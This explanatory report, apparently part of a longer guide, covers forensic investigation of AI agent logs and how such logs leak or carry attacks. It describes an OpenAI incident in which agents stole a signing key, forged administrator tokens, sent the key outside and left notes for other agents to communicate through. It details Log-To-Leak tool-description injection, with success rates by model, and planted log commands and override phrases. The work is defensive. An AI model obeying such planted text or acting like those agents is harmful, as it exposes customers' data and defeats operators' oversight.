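Without the table, Sonnet found every earlier record containing the value in all 64 cases. It then usually assumed that the agent had cited such a record, and it was right in 22 of 26 cases. An investigator without the table can't tell those 22 answers from the four wrong ones, so all 26 would go into the incident report as established facts. Asking a second model is a poor check, since in 11 cases both models gave the same correct answer without evidence to support it.

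With the table, each model still gave 15 answers that the evidence did not justify across all 64 cases. A simple program that searched for the exact value and looked up its label was right every time, including when it had to decline. Investigators should use such a program for these lookups, though it matches only exact text. If the agent had calculated $84.20 by subtracting postage from an order total, the program would have found no source.

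The study covers 13 tasks at one simulated bank and involved no human investigators. The researchers also removed the tables on purpose, so their numbers don't measure how often real logs lack them. The table is still clearly worth saving, because it is small, contains no customer text and lets anyone check a citation. Yun and colleagues also advise keeping the user's original request and the channel through which each input arrived. Without these, an investigator may mistake a document that impersonates the user for the user's own words. Even a complete set of links shows only what the agent cited, and the agent may have cited the bill but taken the number from somewhere else.

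### Why a rerun rarely reproduces the failure

A model usually chooses each word with some randomness. Operators can reduce this by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero and by fixing the seed, the number from which the random choices start. Yun and colleagues did both where the provider allowed it, but they warn that this doesn't guarantee identical output from a hosted model. OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to return the same result. Output can still vary partly because a provider's computers process many requests together, which can cause tiny rounding differences that change a word. In an agent, one changed word may lead to a different search, whose results then affect every later step.

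In a pilot experiment, Yun and colleagues reran their one suitable incident twice unchanged and twice with the suspected input removed. The incident did not recur in any of the four runs. Two reruns without a failure are weak evidence because, at 95% confidence, they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 78%. Ruling out a rate of 10% would take 29 reruns without a failure (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05).

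The systems the agent acts on also change. Even with the old model and policy page restored, the payment system may reject a second refund for the same order. If it accepts the refund, the experiment costs the shop another $84.20.

Reruns are more useful for testing a suspected cause. Wang and colleagues describe systems that keep the earlier steps fixed, change one message or instruction and run the rest again. The shop could start from a snapshot taken just before the refund and run the remaining steps 50 times with the withdrawn policy page and 50 times with the current one, using a dummy payment tool. If the agent issued a refund in 20 of the runs with the withdrawn page and one of the runs with the current page, the withdrawn page very probably contributed. The comparison works only if the unchanged runs sometimes fail, which is why the pilot experiment could not identify a cause. The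 shop still needs the original record to establish what happened on the day, because reruns only measure what tends to happen in that situation.

### What chain of thought can establish

In the July 2026 case, the agents' reasoning pointed to a different motive from the one server logs alone would have suggested. A chain of thought shows what the model wrote before it acted. If that includes a detail found only in the withdrawn policy page, it also shows that the page reached the model. It can also help an investigator find the few steps that matter in a run of thousands.

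The stated reason may still not be the real cause, but an investigator can sometimes test it. If the agent issued the refund because it had read that late parcels qualify for one, the refunds should stop when the investigator corrects the policy page in the snapshot and runs the agent again. If they continue, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete.

The agents in the bank study wrote their explanations on request, so the explanations were not private reasoning. Yun and colleagues found that adding these explanations and citations to the tool log did not help either model find the earlier records that contained a value. Luna's score fell from 60 to 55 out of 64, and Sonnet's fell from 64 to 63. This is only weak evidence that such explanations don't help, because Sonnet had no room to improve and the tool log already contained the answer.

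Operators may not receive the agent's reasoning at all. The fullest recording setting in Anthropic's toolkit saves complete requests and responses but removes the model's extended thinking, Anthropic's term for a chain of thought. If a provider returns a summary of the reasoning instead, the summary may omit the sentence an investigator needs, and the investigator can't quote the summary as the agent's own words.

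An empty reasoning field could mean that the model wrote no reasoning, that the harness failed to save it, or that the provider withheld it. The harness should record which of these applies. Some analysis software reconstructs likely reasoning from the agent's inputs and outputs. Wang and colleagues classify such text as inference, since the agent never produced it, and recommend labelling observed, summarised and inferred material separately.

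### What the software records by default

Many operators never change the default settings, so the defaults determine what evidence exists. OpenTelemetry's conventions leave message content out by default. An operator who opts in can record the content in the trace itself, which suits test systems, or store it elsewhere and put only a reference in the trace. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, partly because the operator can then restrict access to the content without restricting access to the trace.

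Opting in does not guarantee a complete record. Toolmakers may let operators shorten messages, and the conventions specify little more than an identifier and a relevance score for retrieved documents. If the shop records only that the agent retrieved "policy-17" and an employee then edits that page, the shop loses the text that misled the agent. The project has since moved the conventions to a new repository, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*. TrueFoundry, a company that sells AI infrastructure, says content capture is still opt-in under the current conventions.

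Anthropic's Agent SDK exports no monitoring data until the operator turns it on. It then records model names, tool names, durations and usually token counts, but none of the content the agent reads or writes. Four more settings add the user's prompts, the arguments of tool calls, the full inputs and outputs of tools, and the complete model requests and responses. To find out what the model saw, the operator would need the complete requests, which contain the entire conversation history. The operator would also have to save them as files, because the SDK otherwise cuts them off at 60 KB.

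Even then, according to Anthropic, the setting for tool outputs records nothing in some cases, including images, PDF files and any call that raises an error. A failed call to the payment system could explain why an agent tried again and paid twice.

OpenAI made the opposite choice for its own toolkit, also called the Agents SDK. *Integrations and observability*, from OpenAI, says that tracing is normally on by default and that a trace usually includes each model call and the tool calls with their outputs. Operators who want to record less have to change the settings.

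Add-on monitoring software has its own defaults for what to record. Traceloop's *OpenTelemetry OpenAI Agents instrumentation* records prompts and responses unless the operator turns this off, although it builds on a project whose conventions recommend leaving them out by default. Sentry, an error-monitoring company, collects prompts, responses, tool arguments and tool results by default, according to Sentry's *Data Privacy*. Before version 3.0 of its Python toolkit, Sentry collected this content only if the operator opted in, so an engineer who installs what looks like a routine upgrade could start sending customers' messages to an outside company.

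An operator can also lose evidence without noticing. If the monitoring server is unreachable, Anthropic's toolkit by default lets the agent continue, discards the data and reports no error to the application. To check for both problems, the shop can send a test ticket with an invented name and order number through the agent, make one tool call fail on purpose, and then search every log for the invented details and the failed call.

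## How records of agent activity leak

Once the shop records its support agent in full, copies of the refund transcript build up in places that have little to do with refunds. These copies can leak in four ways. An outsider may find a log store open or break into one. Employees and suppliers may have more access than their work requires. An attacker may get the agent to send out its own records. A later agent may read what an earlier one left behind.

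### The path of one transcript

Suppose the shop uses an outside monitoring company, as many operators do. Within a few weeks, the refund transcript may exist in six places:

| Where the transcript is | Who can read it | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Engineers who run the agent, and other programs on the same machine | A redaction setting that misses part of the text |
| Collector, which gathers records from the harness and forwards them | Staff who run the shop's servers | A wrong or forged forwarding address |
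| Monitoring vendor's storage | The vendor's administrators and some of its suppliers | A database without a password, or a breach of the vendor's cloud account |
| Dashboard, the website where staff search and read runs | Everyone with a login, which may include contractors | A stolen login session, or a role with too many permissions |
| Evaluation set, a collection of past runs for testing new versions of the agent | Engineers, outside reviewers and, if the shop publishes it, anyone | A copy on a laptop or a file-sharing site |
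| Backup | Storage administrators, and anyone with permission to copy a disk | Stolen cloud credentials, or a copy that outlives the original |

The shop could reduce the risk at every later stage by removing the customer's details inside the harness, but this depends on the redaction covering every field. LangChain's LangSmith, a widely used monitoring service, gives operators software with a setting that hides the model's outputs. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-41182* (2026), an entry in a public list of software flaws, this setting did not apply to streamed output, which a model delivers piece by piece as it writes. The software saved each piece as a separate event, but the redaction code checked only the main input and output fields. An operator who had turned the setting on could still have been sending LangSmith the text it was meant to hide.

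Records can also leak if an attacker can choose where they are sent. When one service calls another, it can attach an identifier to the request that links their records. GCVE (2026), another database of software flaws, reports that LangSmith's software also accepted a destination for trace data in the same part of the request. An attacker could put the address of their own server in a request, and the software would send trace data there. Operators should accept only an identifier from outside and set the destination themselves.

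The evaluation set is easy to overlook because engineers create it for a good reason. They copy the transcript into a set of test cases to check whether the next version of the agent would repeat the mistaken refund. The original's access rules and deletion date may not apply to the copy. Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026) left their own raw traces out of the test materials they released for *Log-To-Leak*, a study of attacks on agents, because service responses, error messages and command lines in the traces might expose credentials. Those traces came from experiments with tasks the researchers had chosen, whereas a shop's traces contain whatever its customers wrote.

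If the shop deletes transcripts after 30 days but keeps backups for a year, it has in effect kept the transcripts for a year. A copied disk also lacks the protection of the server it came from. OpenAI reported that on July 19, 2026, agents inside its systems attached a clone of a server's disk to a container they controlled. OpenAI didn't describe the clone as a backup, but anyone who can attach a backup disk this way can read its unencrypted files without logging in to the original server.

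### Open databases and breached vendors

In January 2025, the cloud-security company Wiz checked which of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's systems were reachable from the internet. Within minutes, its researchers found a database that required no password. One table held more than a million log entries, dating back to January 6, with users' chats and secret keys in plain text. The researchers only looked at the database's contents, but an attacker could have taken full control of it and, depending on its configuration, read passwords and other files from the server. DeepSeek secured the database promptly after Wiz reported it.

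The table had a column for span names, so it apparently held the kind of trace data that monitoring software collects. A company may guard its main customer database and still expose the same conversations through a system its engineers think of as a debugging tool.

Later that year, the security company Miggo Security found an attack on LangSmith's dashboard that a password would not have stopped. A web link could set which server the dashboard fetched data from, and the dashboard did not check whether that server was trustworthy. If an employee who was logged in to LangSmith visited a malicious page, the page could open the dashboard with the attacker's server in the link. Without the employee typing anything, their browser would then send that server a session token, the code that proves a user is logged in. The attacker had five minutes to use the token.

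With the account, an attacker could read the agent's instructions and the raw results of its tool calls, such as customer records and database queries. The attacker could also delete projects, so the flaw could destroy evidence as well as expose it. Miggo reported the flaw on December 1, 2025. LangChain fixed its hosted service by December 15 and released a patch on December 20 for customers who run LangSmith on their own servers. (Another part of Miggo's report dates the hosted fix to December 20 as well.) In its January advisory, LangChain reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

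SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that in May 2026 intruders accessed one of the cloud accounts of Braintrust, a company that helps customers monitor and evaluate AI systems. This probably gave them the keys that customers use to access AI models. Braintrust discovered the breach on May 4 and told customers the next day. It knew of one affected customer, and three more had reported suspicious jumps in their use of AI models.

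The reported loss included keys but no transcripts. A monitoring company needs a customer's keys to run prompts on the customer's behalf, for example to compare two versions of an agent, but not to store records. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security told SecurityWeek that every such tool "becomes a credential warehouse". An operator who only wants storage can avoid this risk by not giving the vendor any keys.

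A breach at Mixpanel, which analysed use of OpenAI's website for developers, did less damage because Mixpanel held less data. In November 2025, an attacker exported a dataset with names, email addresses and approximate locations. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI API Users Hit With Third-Party Security Breach* quotes OpenAI as saying that no chats, API requests, passwords or keys were exposed. The original announcement named only API users, but OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) now says the breach also affected some ChatGPT users, including people who had submitted help-centre tickets.

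The shop could limit its losses in the same way, by sending the monitoring vendor only the times, costs and tool names of each run and keeping the transcript text in its own storage. The vendor's dashboard would be less convenient for debugging, because an engineer would have to open a second system to read what the customer wrote.

### Access that is wider than the job

Many people who read private conversations do so at their employer's request. Fortune (2025) reports on Business Insider's interviews with four contract workers who reviewed people's conversations with Meta's chatbots to help improve the chatbots. The workers, who came through the outside companies Alignerr and Outlier, saw users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses. They thought unredacted personal data was more common in Meta's projects than in similar work for other clients. Four accounts are too few to establish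 how common it was across Meta, but they are good evidence that outside reviewers received such data.

Support tickets are especially likely to contain secrets, because customers include whatever they think will help. In August 2025, Cloudflare (2025), a network services company, learned that an intruder had entered its customer-support system through a breach at a supplier, Salesloft Drift. Cloudflare urged customers to treat any logs, access tokens or passwords they had shared in support tickets as compromised. The shop's transcripts include its tickets, so anyone who can read either can see a password that a customer put in a ticket.

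Monitoring platforms try to limit access by assigning roles, but a role sometimes gives users more access than its name suggests. OSV's *CVE-2026-41487* (2026), an entry in an open database of software flaws, describes an example in Langfuse, an open-source platform for monitoring and testing AI applications. Users with the ordinary "member" role could retrieve their organisation's stored keys for AI models. The flaw was present from version 3.68.0 until the developers fixed it in 3.167.0.

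Langfuse's *Responsible Disclosure* lists several other flaws that outside researchers reported. Revoked keys could keep working, so a contractor might still have had access after a shop removed their key. Members with any role could invite new users into an organisation, and people with editing rights could redirect stored credentials to a server they controlled. A company that invites and publishes reports will appear to have more flaws than one that does neither, so the list doesn't show that Langfuse is less secure than its competitors.

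A software flaw can let someone with access to traces read other files too. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59152* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes such a flaw in the LangSmith software that operators install on their servers. An attacker who could send a request to such a server could make it upload any of its files to LangSmith as an attachment to a trace. The attacker then needed an account with access to the traces to retrieve the file. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-59152*, a Croatian notice on the same flaw, lists a low-privilege user, a contractor and a colleague's compromised account as examples.

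The shop can check for excessive access by comparing who can open full transcripts with who can look up customers in the account database. Anyone who can open the transcripts but not look up customers can see customer data that the shop has chosen not to show them directly.

### How an agent can send its records to an attacker

An attacker may be able to get a transcript's contents without access to any log store, because those contents pass through the model's context during the run and the model can put them into a tool call. Hu and colleagues studied an attack that makes an agent do this by asking it to keep a log.

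The attack uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. An MCP server offers one or more tools, each with a name, a description and a list of the inputs it needs. The descriptions become part of the model's context, so whoever writes one can use it to give the model instructions.

Suppose the shop adds an MCP server that converts currencies, and the server belongs to an attacker. The server also has a tool for saving logs, and the description of the currency tool contains an instruction to use the logging tool before replying to the user. The support agent looks up the customer's account through the shop's own server, finds the parcel and prepares its answer. It then sends the customer's question, the account record and the answer to the attacker's logging tool before giving the customer a correct reply about the parcel.

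Hu and colleagues assume that the attacker can write only the text that describes their own tools and can keep whatever the agent sends. The attacker can't see the shop's instructions or the customer's question in advance, alter anyone else's tools, or force the shop to install the server. The attack works only if the shop enables the malicious server alongside the one that handles the real task, the harness shows the model the malicious description, and nothing independently blocks the call to the logging tool. The first condition is the hardest for an attacker to bring about, though a shop that installs free tools without reviewing them may enable the server on its own.

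### Testing Log-To-Leak

The researchers wrote instructions with four parts: when to log, which tool to use, an official-sounding reason and a statement that logging was compulsory. They tested these instructions with 555 requests on five MCP servers: GitHub (software projects), Mapbox (maps and routes), PayPal (payments), YFinance (stock-market data) and Playwright (browser control). The four models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers averaged the results for each combination of model and server over five differently worded instructions.

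They used two measures. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the agent called the logging tool after its last legitimate call and just before its reply. Logging accuracy is the share of the intended information that arrived correctly in those successful runs. The intended information consisted of four items: the user's request, the name of the server that handled the last legitimate call, that server's response and the agent's reply. The first two had to match exactly, while the responses only had to be sufficiently similar in wording. In this table, each cell gives the success rate followed by the accuracy:

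| Model | GitHub | Mapbox | PayPal | YFinance | Playwright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% / 95% | 77% / 87% | 86% / 89% | 84% / 82% | 79% / 83% |
| GPT-5 | 100% / 94% | 100% / 96% | 100% / 95% | No valid tool calls | No valid tool calls |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% / 86% | 100% / 77% | 96% / 80% | 99% / 78% | 100% / 81% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% / 94% | 87% / 80% | 95% / 90% | 90% / 89% | 94% / 91% |

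GPT-5's two results are missing because it wrote its tool calls for those servers in an invalid format, which also prevented it from completing the ordinary tasks. The missing results do not mean that it resisted the attack.

Multiplying the success rate by the accuracy score gives the share of the targeted information that reached the attacker. For GPT-4o on GitHub, which has the lowest success rate in the table, that share is still about 59% (0.626 × 0.948). The accuracy score may also understate the harm, because an agent could score zero for paraphrasing a customer's record even if the paraphrase revealed everything in it.

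In 16 of the 18 working combinations, the attack changed the agent's task completion rate by less than seven percentage points. The exceptions were GPT-5 on GitHub, where the rate fell from 72% to 51%, and GPT-5 on Mapbox, where it fell from 51% to 33%. The stable results on YFinance and Playwright mean less, because the agents completed fewer than a quarter of those tasks even without the attack. On PayPal, however, three of the four models completed more than 85% of their tasks without the attack, and none of the four lost more than 2.4 points under it.

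Token use rose under attack in 13 of the 18 combinations, and for Claude Sonnet 4 on YFinance it nearly doubled, from about 51,000 to 95,000. But an alarm for unusually high token use would have missed the attack on GPT-5, which used fewer tokens than normal on all three servers where the attack worked.

The experiments used the researchers' own logging tools and no real customer data. The four models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current models. The researchers also reproduced the attack in two products, the code editor Cursor with GPT-5.1 and the Claude Desktop app with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tested only one configuration of each, which shows that the attack works outside the laboratory but not how often it succeeds.

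### Why a request to log looks harmless

Software routinely keeps logs, often because a law or company policy requires it, and a model has little basis for knowing which logging tools its operator approved. Legitimate tool descriptions also include instructions on when and how to call the tool. A malicious instruction differs mainly in where the data goes, which can't be determined from a tool name such as "save logs".

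The request also doesn't interfere with the user's task, because the agent can finish the work, make one more call and give the same answer. This may explain why two existing prompt-injection methods did much worse when the researchers adapted them to the same purpose. With GPT-4o on GitHub, each succeeded in under 5% of runs and cut task completion by more than 11 points. A simpler request to call the logging tool after the main task succeeded in 38% of runs with GPT-4o and more than 99% with Claude Sonnet 4, so the four-part wording was hardly necessary, at least for that second model.

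The researchers tested five defences, all with GPT-4o and GitHub. Without any defence, the attack succeeded in 62.6% of runs. Prompt sandwiching, which repeats the original request after the untrusted text, reduced this to 59.6%. A model that reviewed tool descriptions for danger rejected only 11% of the malicious ones, and the rest succeeded 55.4% of the time. With IPIGuard, which plans the agent's tool calls in advance, the attack succeeded in 60.5% of runs. IPIGuard is designed to stop instructions in tool results from changing the plan, but a tool description is already in the context when planning starts.

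The other two defences try to detect malicious text. DataSentinel classified all 100 malicious descriptions as safe. An instruction detector flagged 91 of the 100, but also 136 of 159 harmless descriptions. If 10 in every 1,000 tool descriptions were malicious, this detector would flag about nine of them and roughly 850 harmless ones, so an engineer would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

Because GPT-4o on GitHub had the lowest success rate of the 18 combinations, these tests do not show how the defences would perform with a model that almost always complies. But they suggest that the operator should control where data may go instead of trying to judge the text of a description. Hu and colleagues propose three measures, which they did not test: the harness could allow only approved tools, check whether data from one server is about to go to another, and ask the user to confirm unexpected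 logging calls. The check on data between servers seems the most useful for the shop, since a currency converter doesn't need a customer's address. Confirmation is weaker, because a customer asked to approve a "log" is likely to click yes.

An investigator can find the attack if the harness records every tool call with its arguments. But the run looks successful, so the shop will miss the theft if it keeps detailed records only of runs that failed or issued a refund. It should keep at least the list of calls for every run and search it for tools that received data they did not need.

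### Leftover keys on July 19, 2026

The fourth route is from one agent to another, without an outside attacker. During the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents left files in Artifactory, the shared package server, and other agents later found and used them.

On July 13, agents used a flaw in how Artifactory handled Ruby packages to run their own code on the server and steal its signing key. Artifactory signs login tokens with this key and accepts any token with a valid signature, so anyone with the key can issue a token that grants administrator rights. The agents issued one that morning.

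Six days later, in a separate test, agents running on a different OpenAI model regained administrator access using what earlier activity had left in Artifactory's cache. The encrypted key, the material to decrypt it and code for forging tokens were in parts of the cache that anyone on the network could read without logging in. The agents decrypted the key and forged a new token. As OpenAI points out, they could create new credentials whenever they wanted, so they did not need to keep a hidden program running on the server. OpenAI deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, but that does not stop someone who can still sign tokens.

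These agents could read a few files and benefit from several days of other agents' work. Agents can also pass on information this way without intending to. OpenAI found that during training some agents had written notes into shared systems as memory, or just to test whether they could. Other agents that found the notes sometimes inferred that they were not alone and began using the same place to communicate.

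An untouched cache is valuable to investigators because it shows which files the intruders created, in what order, and how their method worked. But leaving those files in place also gives the next agent that can reach them the instructions and keys to repeat the attack. The danger is greater with agents than with most human intruders because an operator may start hundreds of new runs on the same systems the next day.

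Deleting the files is a poor solution because it destroys the evidence and doesn't help if another copy exists. In this case, the agents had already sent the signing key to an outside site. The operator has to replace the key, which makes every copy useless, and move the evidence to storage that no agent can reach. OpenAI did something similar on July 5, when it preserved the first compromised server's storage offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It did not do so after the July 13 theft because it did not discover the intrusion until July 19.

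A careful clean-up may not remove everything that earlier agents passed on. OpenAI notes that the agents behind the new July 8 message board had been trained while the old board was running. So old runs can influence later agents through training as well as leftover files, which is another reason to control which transcripts go into training and evaluation sets.

The shop has the same problem on a smaller scale if its support agent saves notes in a folder that all runs share. A password-reset link from one customer's ticket could stay there until another customer's run reads it. The shop can instead give each run its own temporary folder. When the run ends, the shop can copy what an investigator might need and then erase the folder. Before a new agent learns from old transcripts, the shop should remove any credentials from them, cancel those that still work, and check for instructions hidden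 by an attacker.

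## When log text carries instructions to its reader

A support transcript can harm its reader even with every password removed, because it still contains whatever the customer wrote in the ticket, including instructions. In the paper Log-To-Leak, planted text made an agent send out its records. An attacker can also plant text that stays in a log until an engineer, a program or another language model reads it during an investigation.

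### Forged log lines

Log injection is older than language models, and in its classical form it deceives people and ordinary software. Most logs put each event on its own line. If a program copies a user's input into the log unchanged, it also copies any line breaks. In an example from OpenSSF, a foundation that works on the security of open-source software, a visitor enters a username made up of "guest", a line break and some text in the format of a log entry. The login fails, and the log then shows two failures:

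```
WARNING:root:User login failed for: 'guest'
WARNING:root:User login failed for: 'administrator'
```

Nobody tried to log in as the administrator. The program can prevent this by escaping the input, which here means writing the line break as the two visible characters `\n`. The log then contains a single line, such as this one:

```
Login refused, name given: "guest'\nWARNING:root:User login failed for: 'administrator"
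```

An analyst now sees one failed attempt with a strange username. Escaping loses no evidence, because everything the visitor typed is still there. MITRE's *CWE-117*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, warns that forged lines can hide an attacker's tracks or implicate someone else, and that stray characters can make a log unusable by the software that processes it.

### Why escaping doesn't protect a model

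Escaping works because a line break has a special meaning for the software that reads the log, and the escaped version doesn't. But the sentence "A supervisor has approved this refund" contains no special characters to escape. It means the same thing to a language model however the program formats it, and the model has to understand the ticket to analyse it.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares language models with databases. A program can send a database its commands and data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. A language model receives both as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can label part of the text as data and train the model to treat it that way, but they can't guarantee that it will. David C thinks prompt injection may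 never be fully preventable and advises developers to limit what a misled model can do.

The planted text doesn't have to look like an instruction. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that diagnose and repair faults in online services. They sent three test applications faulty requests containing a false diagnosis, which the applications logged along with the resulting errors. The diagnosis blamed the errors on some component and recommended a change that would weaken the system's security. Agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 adopted the recommendation in about 90% of 180 trials. The researchers also tried ten standard prompt injections, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, on the agent and application pair that had been easiest to attack, but none worked. The false diagnosis was probably more effective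 because the agents were looking for a cause and a fix, and it supplied both.

### LogJack: planted commands in cloud logs

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) measured how often models that debug cloud systems run commands planted in logs. An attacker needs no special access, because an application that fails on a user's input often logs that input with the error. Shah wrote 42 test entries for five kinds of record: application logs, stored error reports, output from automated software builds, records of account activity, and logs from small cloud programs. Ten were harmless controls. The other 32 contained planted commands, six of which would have run the attacker's own code. Some were obvious, with phrases like "SYSTEM OVERRIDE", while others imitated ordinary repair notes and cited an invented company procedure.

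Eight models read each payload five times under each of three standing prompts. The active prompt told the model that it could investigate and fix problems, the passive prompt added that it must not carry out any fixes, and the encouraged prompt told it to carry out fixes directly. The test software intercepted the commands, so none of them took effect. Under the active prompt, the results were:

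| Model | Ran the planted command (95% interval) | Ran any dangerous command | Ran one on harmless logs | Detected the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% (79.9–91.2) | 99.4% | 44% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% (45.7–61.7) | 88.1% | 2% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% (44.5–60.4) | 62.5% | 2% | 9% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% (25.9–41.0) | 41.2% | 0% | 9% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% (10.4–22.2) | 57.5% | 4% | 10% |
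| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% (7.3–17.9) | 42.5% | 0% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% (4.9–14.2) | 15.6% | 18% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% (0.0–2.3) | 19.4% | 0% | 72% |

The intervals are probably too narrow because they treat each model's 160 trials as independent, when the trials were five repeats of the same 32 payloads. GPT-4o resisted one obvious payload all five times and followed one disguised payload all five times, which suggests that repeats of a payload tend to give the same result. If they always did, the upper limit for Sonnet would be about 11% instead of 2.3%.

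A model can detect an attack and still be influenced by it. Sonnet never ran a planted command as written, but in 19% of trials it ran some other dangerous command, which it never did on the harmless logs. Gemini once removed a suspicious web address from a planted command and then tried to run the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system.

The passive prompt helped a lot, although Llama still ran the planted command in 30.0% of trials (23.0–37.7). No other model ran it in more than 1.9%. For the encouraged prompt, Shah reports attack results only for the six payloads that would have run the attacker's code. GPT-4o followed these in 28 of 30 trials, up from 22 under the active prompt, while Llama's count fell from 29 to 19. The two Claude models never followed them under any prompt.

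Shah also ran the payloads through four filters meant to detect prompt injection. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught one of the 32 attacks, Google's Model Armor caught none, and an open-source classifier from ProtectAI caught one and wrongly flagged a harmless control. Amazon's filter does not inspect tool results. The filters recognised the same planted text when it appeared without the surrounding log format, so the timestamps and error messages apparently made it look legitimate. Checking the commands the models tried to run worked better, because dangerous commands have recognisable patterns, but Shah reports only partial success and gives no rates. Pasquini and colleagues got similar results with their false diagnoses. Microsoft's and Meta's filters missed all of them, and DataSentinel caught 15%. None of the three flagged any harmless text, so an operator who judged them only by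 their false alarms would think they worked well.

### Why summaries are easier to corrupt

An analyst that can't run commands can still be misled. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, had GPT-4o-mini read security logs and either classify each event, summarise it or recommend a response. For each condition they generated 200 log entries, 120 of which recorded an attack, and added planted text to those 120. The text belonged to one of four classes:

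- a direct order to ignore previous instructions
- a false claim of authority, such as a note from a security administrator that the event is harmless
- fake structure, which makes the log appear to end and a verdict to follow
- an order disguised as encoded data.

They tested all of these with four defence modes. The naive mode used a bare prompt. The structured mode labelled each log field as untrusted data. The other two modes built on the structured one: the sanitised mode also removed suspicious phrases before the model read the log, and the constrained mode limited the output to a few prepared answers. The orders disguised as encoded data never worked, and the direct orders never worked on classification and succeeded at most 15% of the time on the other tasks. The two remaining classes misled the model much more often:

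| Task and planted text | Naive | Structured | Sanitised | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classification, fake structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, fake structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation, fake structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

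Classifying an event takes one decision, but summarising it also involves choosing which evidence to include and how certain to sound. Planted text can affect any of these choices. In the naive mode, fake structure never produced a summary with an explicit "benign" label, yet 96% of the summaries omitted the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was necessary. An automatic check for the word "benign" would have missed all of them. The model could describe the attacks, and did so every time the planted text was disguised as encoded data.

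Pandey and Bhujang report that the average success rate across all classes and tasks fell from 26.6% in the naive mode to 11.8% in the constrained mode. Those averages include the two classes that rarely worked. For false authority and fake structure alone, the average fell from about 51% to 24%. These figures are a better guide to how often an attacker who knew what worked would succeed.

These rates come from artificial logs and one small model, GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) found that GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4o-mini at separating real security alerts from false ones when the alerts contained no planted text. GPT-4o-mini is therefore a poor stand-in for newer models, though this result doesn't show that they resist planted text. The newest models in LogJack date from early 2026 and did much better than the older ones, but LogJack tested whether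 they ran commands, not whether they wrote accurate summaries. The shop should therefore test its own model on its own kind of log, because predictions based on other research can be wrong. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst from earlier research, and it predicted that direct orders would fool the naive classifier 92% of the time, but the real rate was zero.

### Products that acted on planted log text

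In December 2024, the security company Tenable reported a flaw of this kind in Gemini Cloud Assist, which explains logs to users of Google's cloud. *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) describes how an attacker could send a request to a customer's public service with instructions in the field that normally identifies the visitor's browser. The service logged the request, and when the customer later asked Gemini to explain the log, the answer could include a link to a fake login page.

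Tenable's *The Trifecta* notes that even a general question from the customer about why some users were having trouble could make Gemini look up the poisoned entry, and that the interface hid the planted text unless the customer expanded the details. Tenable also suggested that an attacker could have used Gemini to search the customer's cloud for security weaknesses, but it demonstrated only the fake link. Google reported the flaw fixed on March 5, 2025, after stopping Gemini's log summaries from displaying clickable links. This removed the easiest way to exploit the flaw, but a summary could still contain false statements.

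In June 2026, the security company Tenet showed that coding agents would run commands they found in error reports. Sentry stored the reports. Its customers put an identifier in their websites' public code so that visitors' browsers can report errors, and anyone can copy the identifier and submit a fake report. According to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*, Tenet found 2,388 organisations with exposed identifiers, and AI assistants at more than 100 companies ran its test code. Forkast, a news site, reports that agents did so even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. Sentry blocked one piece of text but declined to fix the underlying problem, which it called "technically not defensible".

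Tenet presented a broader version in August. SecurityWeek reports that Cloudflare's firewall can block a malicious request and record it word for word, so an agent that reviews blocked requests reads whatever the attacker wrote. Churchill (2026), in *The firewall blocked the attack*, reports that one leading coding agent followed such text in nine of ten attempts and redirected a company's web and email traffic. Tenet also planted fake errors in Datadog, another monitoring service, and got Claude Code to run a malicious package, according to SC Media. Claude Code was using Sonnet 4.6, the model that never ran a planted command in LogJack. The two tests used different harnesses and different text, and someone preparing a demonstration can revise an attack until it works, which Shah did not do. A score of zero on a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist a determined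 attacker.

Even software that only displays logs can be vulnerable. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* describes a flaw in the OpenAI platform page where developers read their agents' conversations. An attacker could plant text in a source an agent would read, and data from the conversation could leak when a developer opened the log. OpenAI confirmed the flaw after PromptArmor published it and said it was working on a fix.

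### A reading model without tools

The shop's safest option is to give transcripts to a model that can only read them and return text. An engineer or a simple program fetches the files, and the model has no tools, network access or shared memory. As Shah points out, an agent that can only read can't change permissions or run an attacker's code, whatever the log contains. David C recommends a rule of thumb, proposed on social media, that a model that reads an outsider's text should have no more privileges than the outsider. The shop's customers can't issue refunds, so a model that reads their tickets to investigate refunds shouldn't be able to either.

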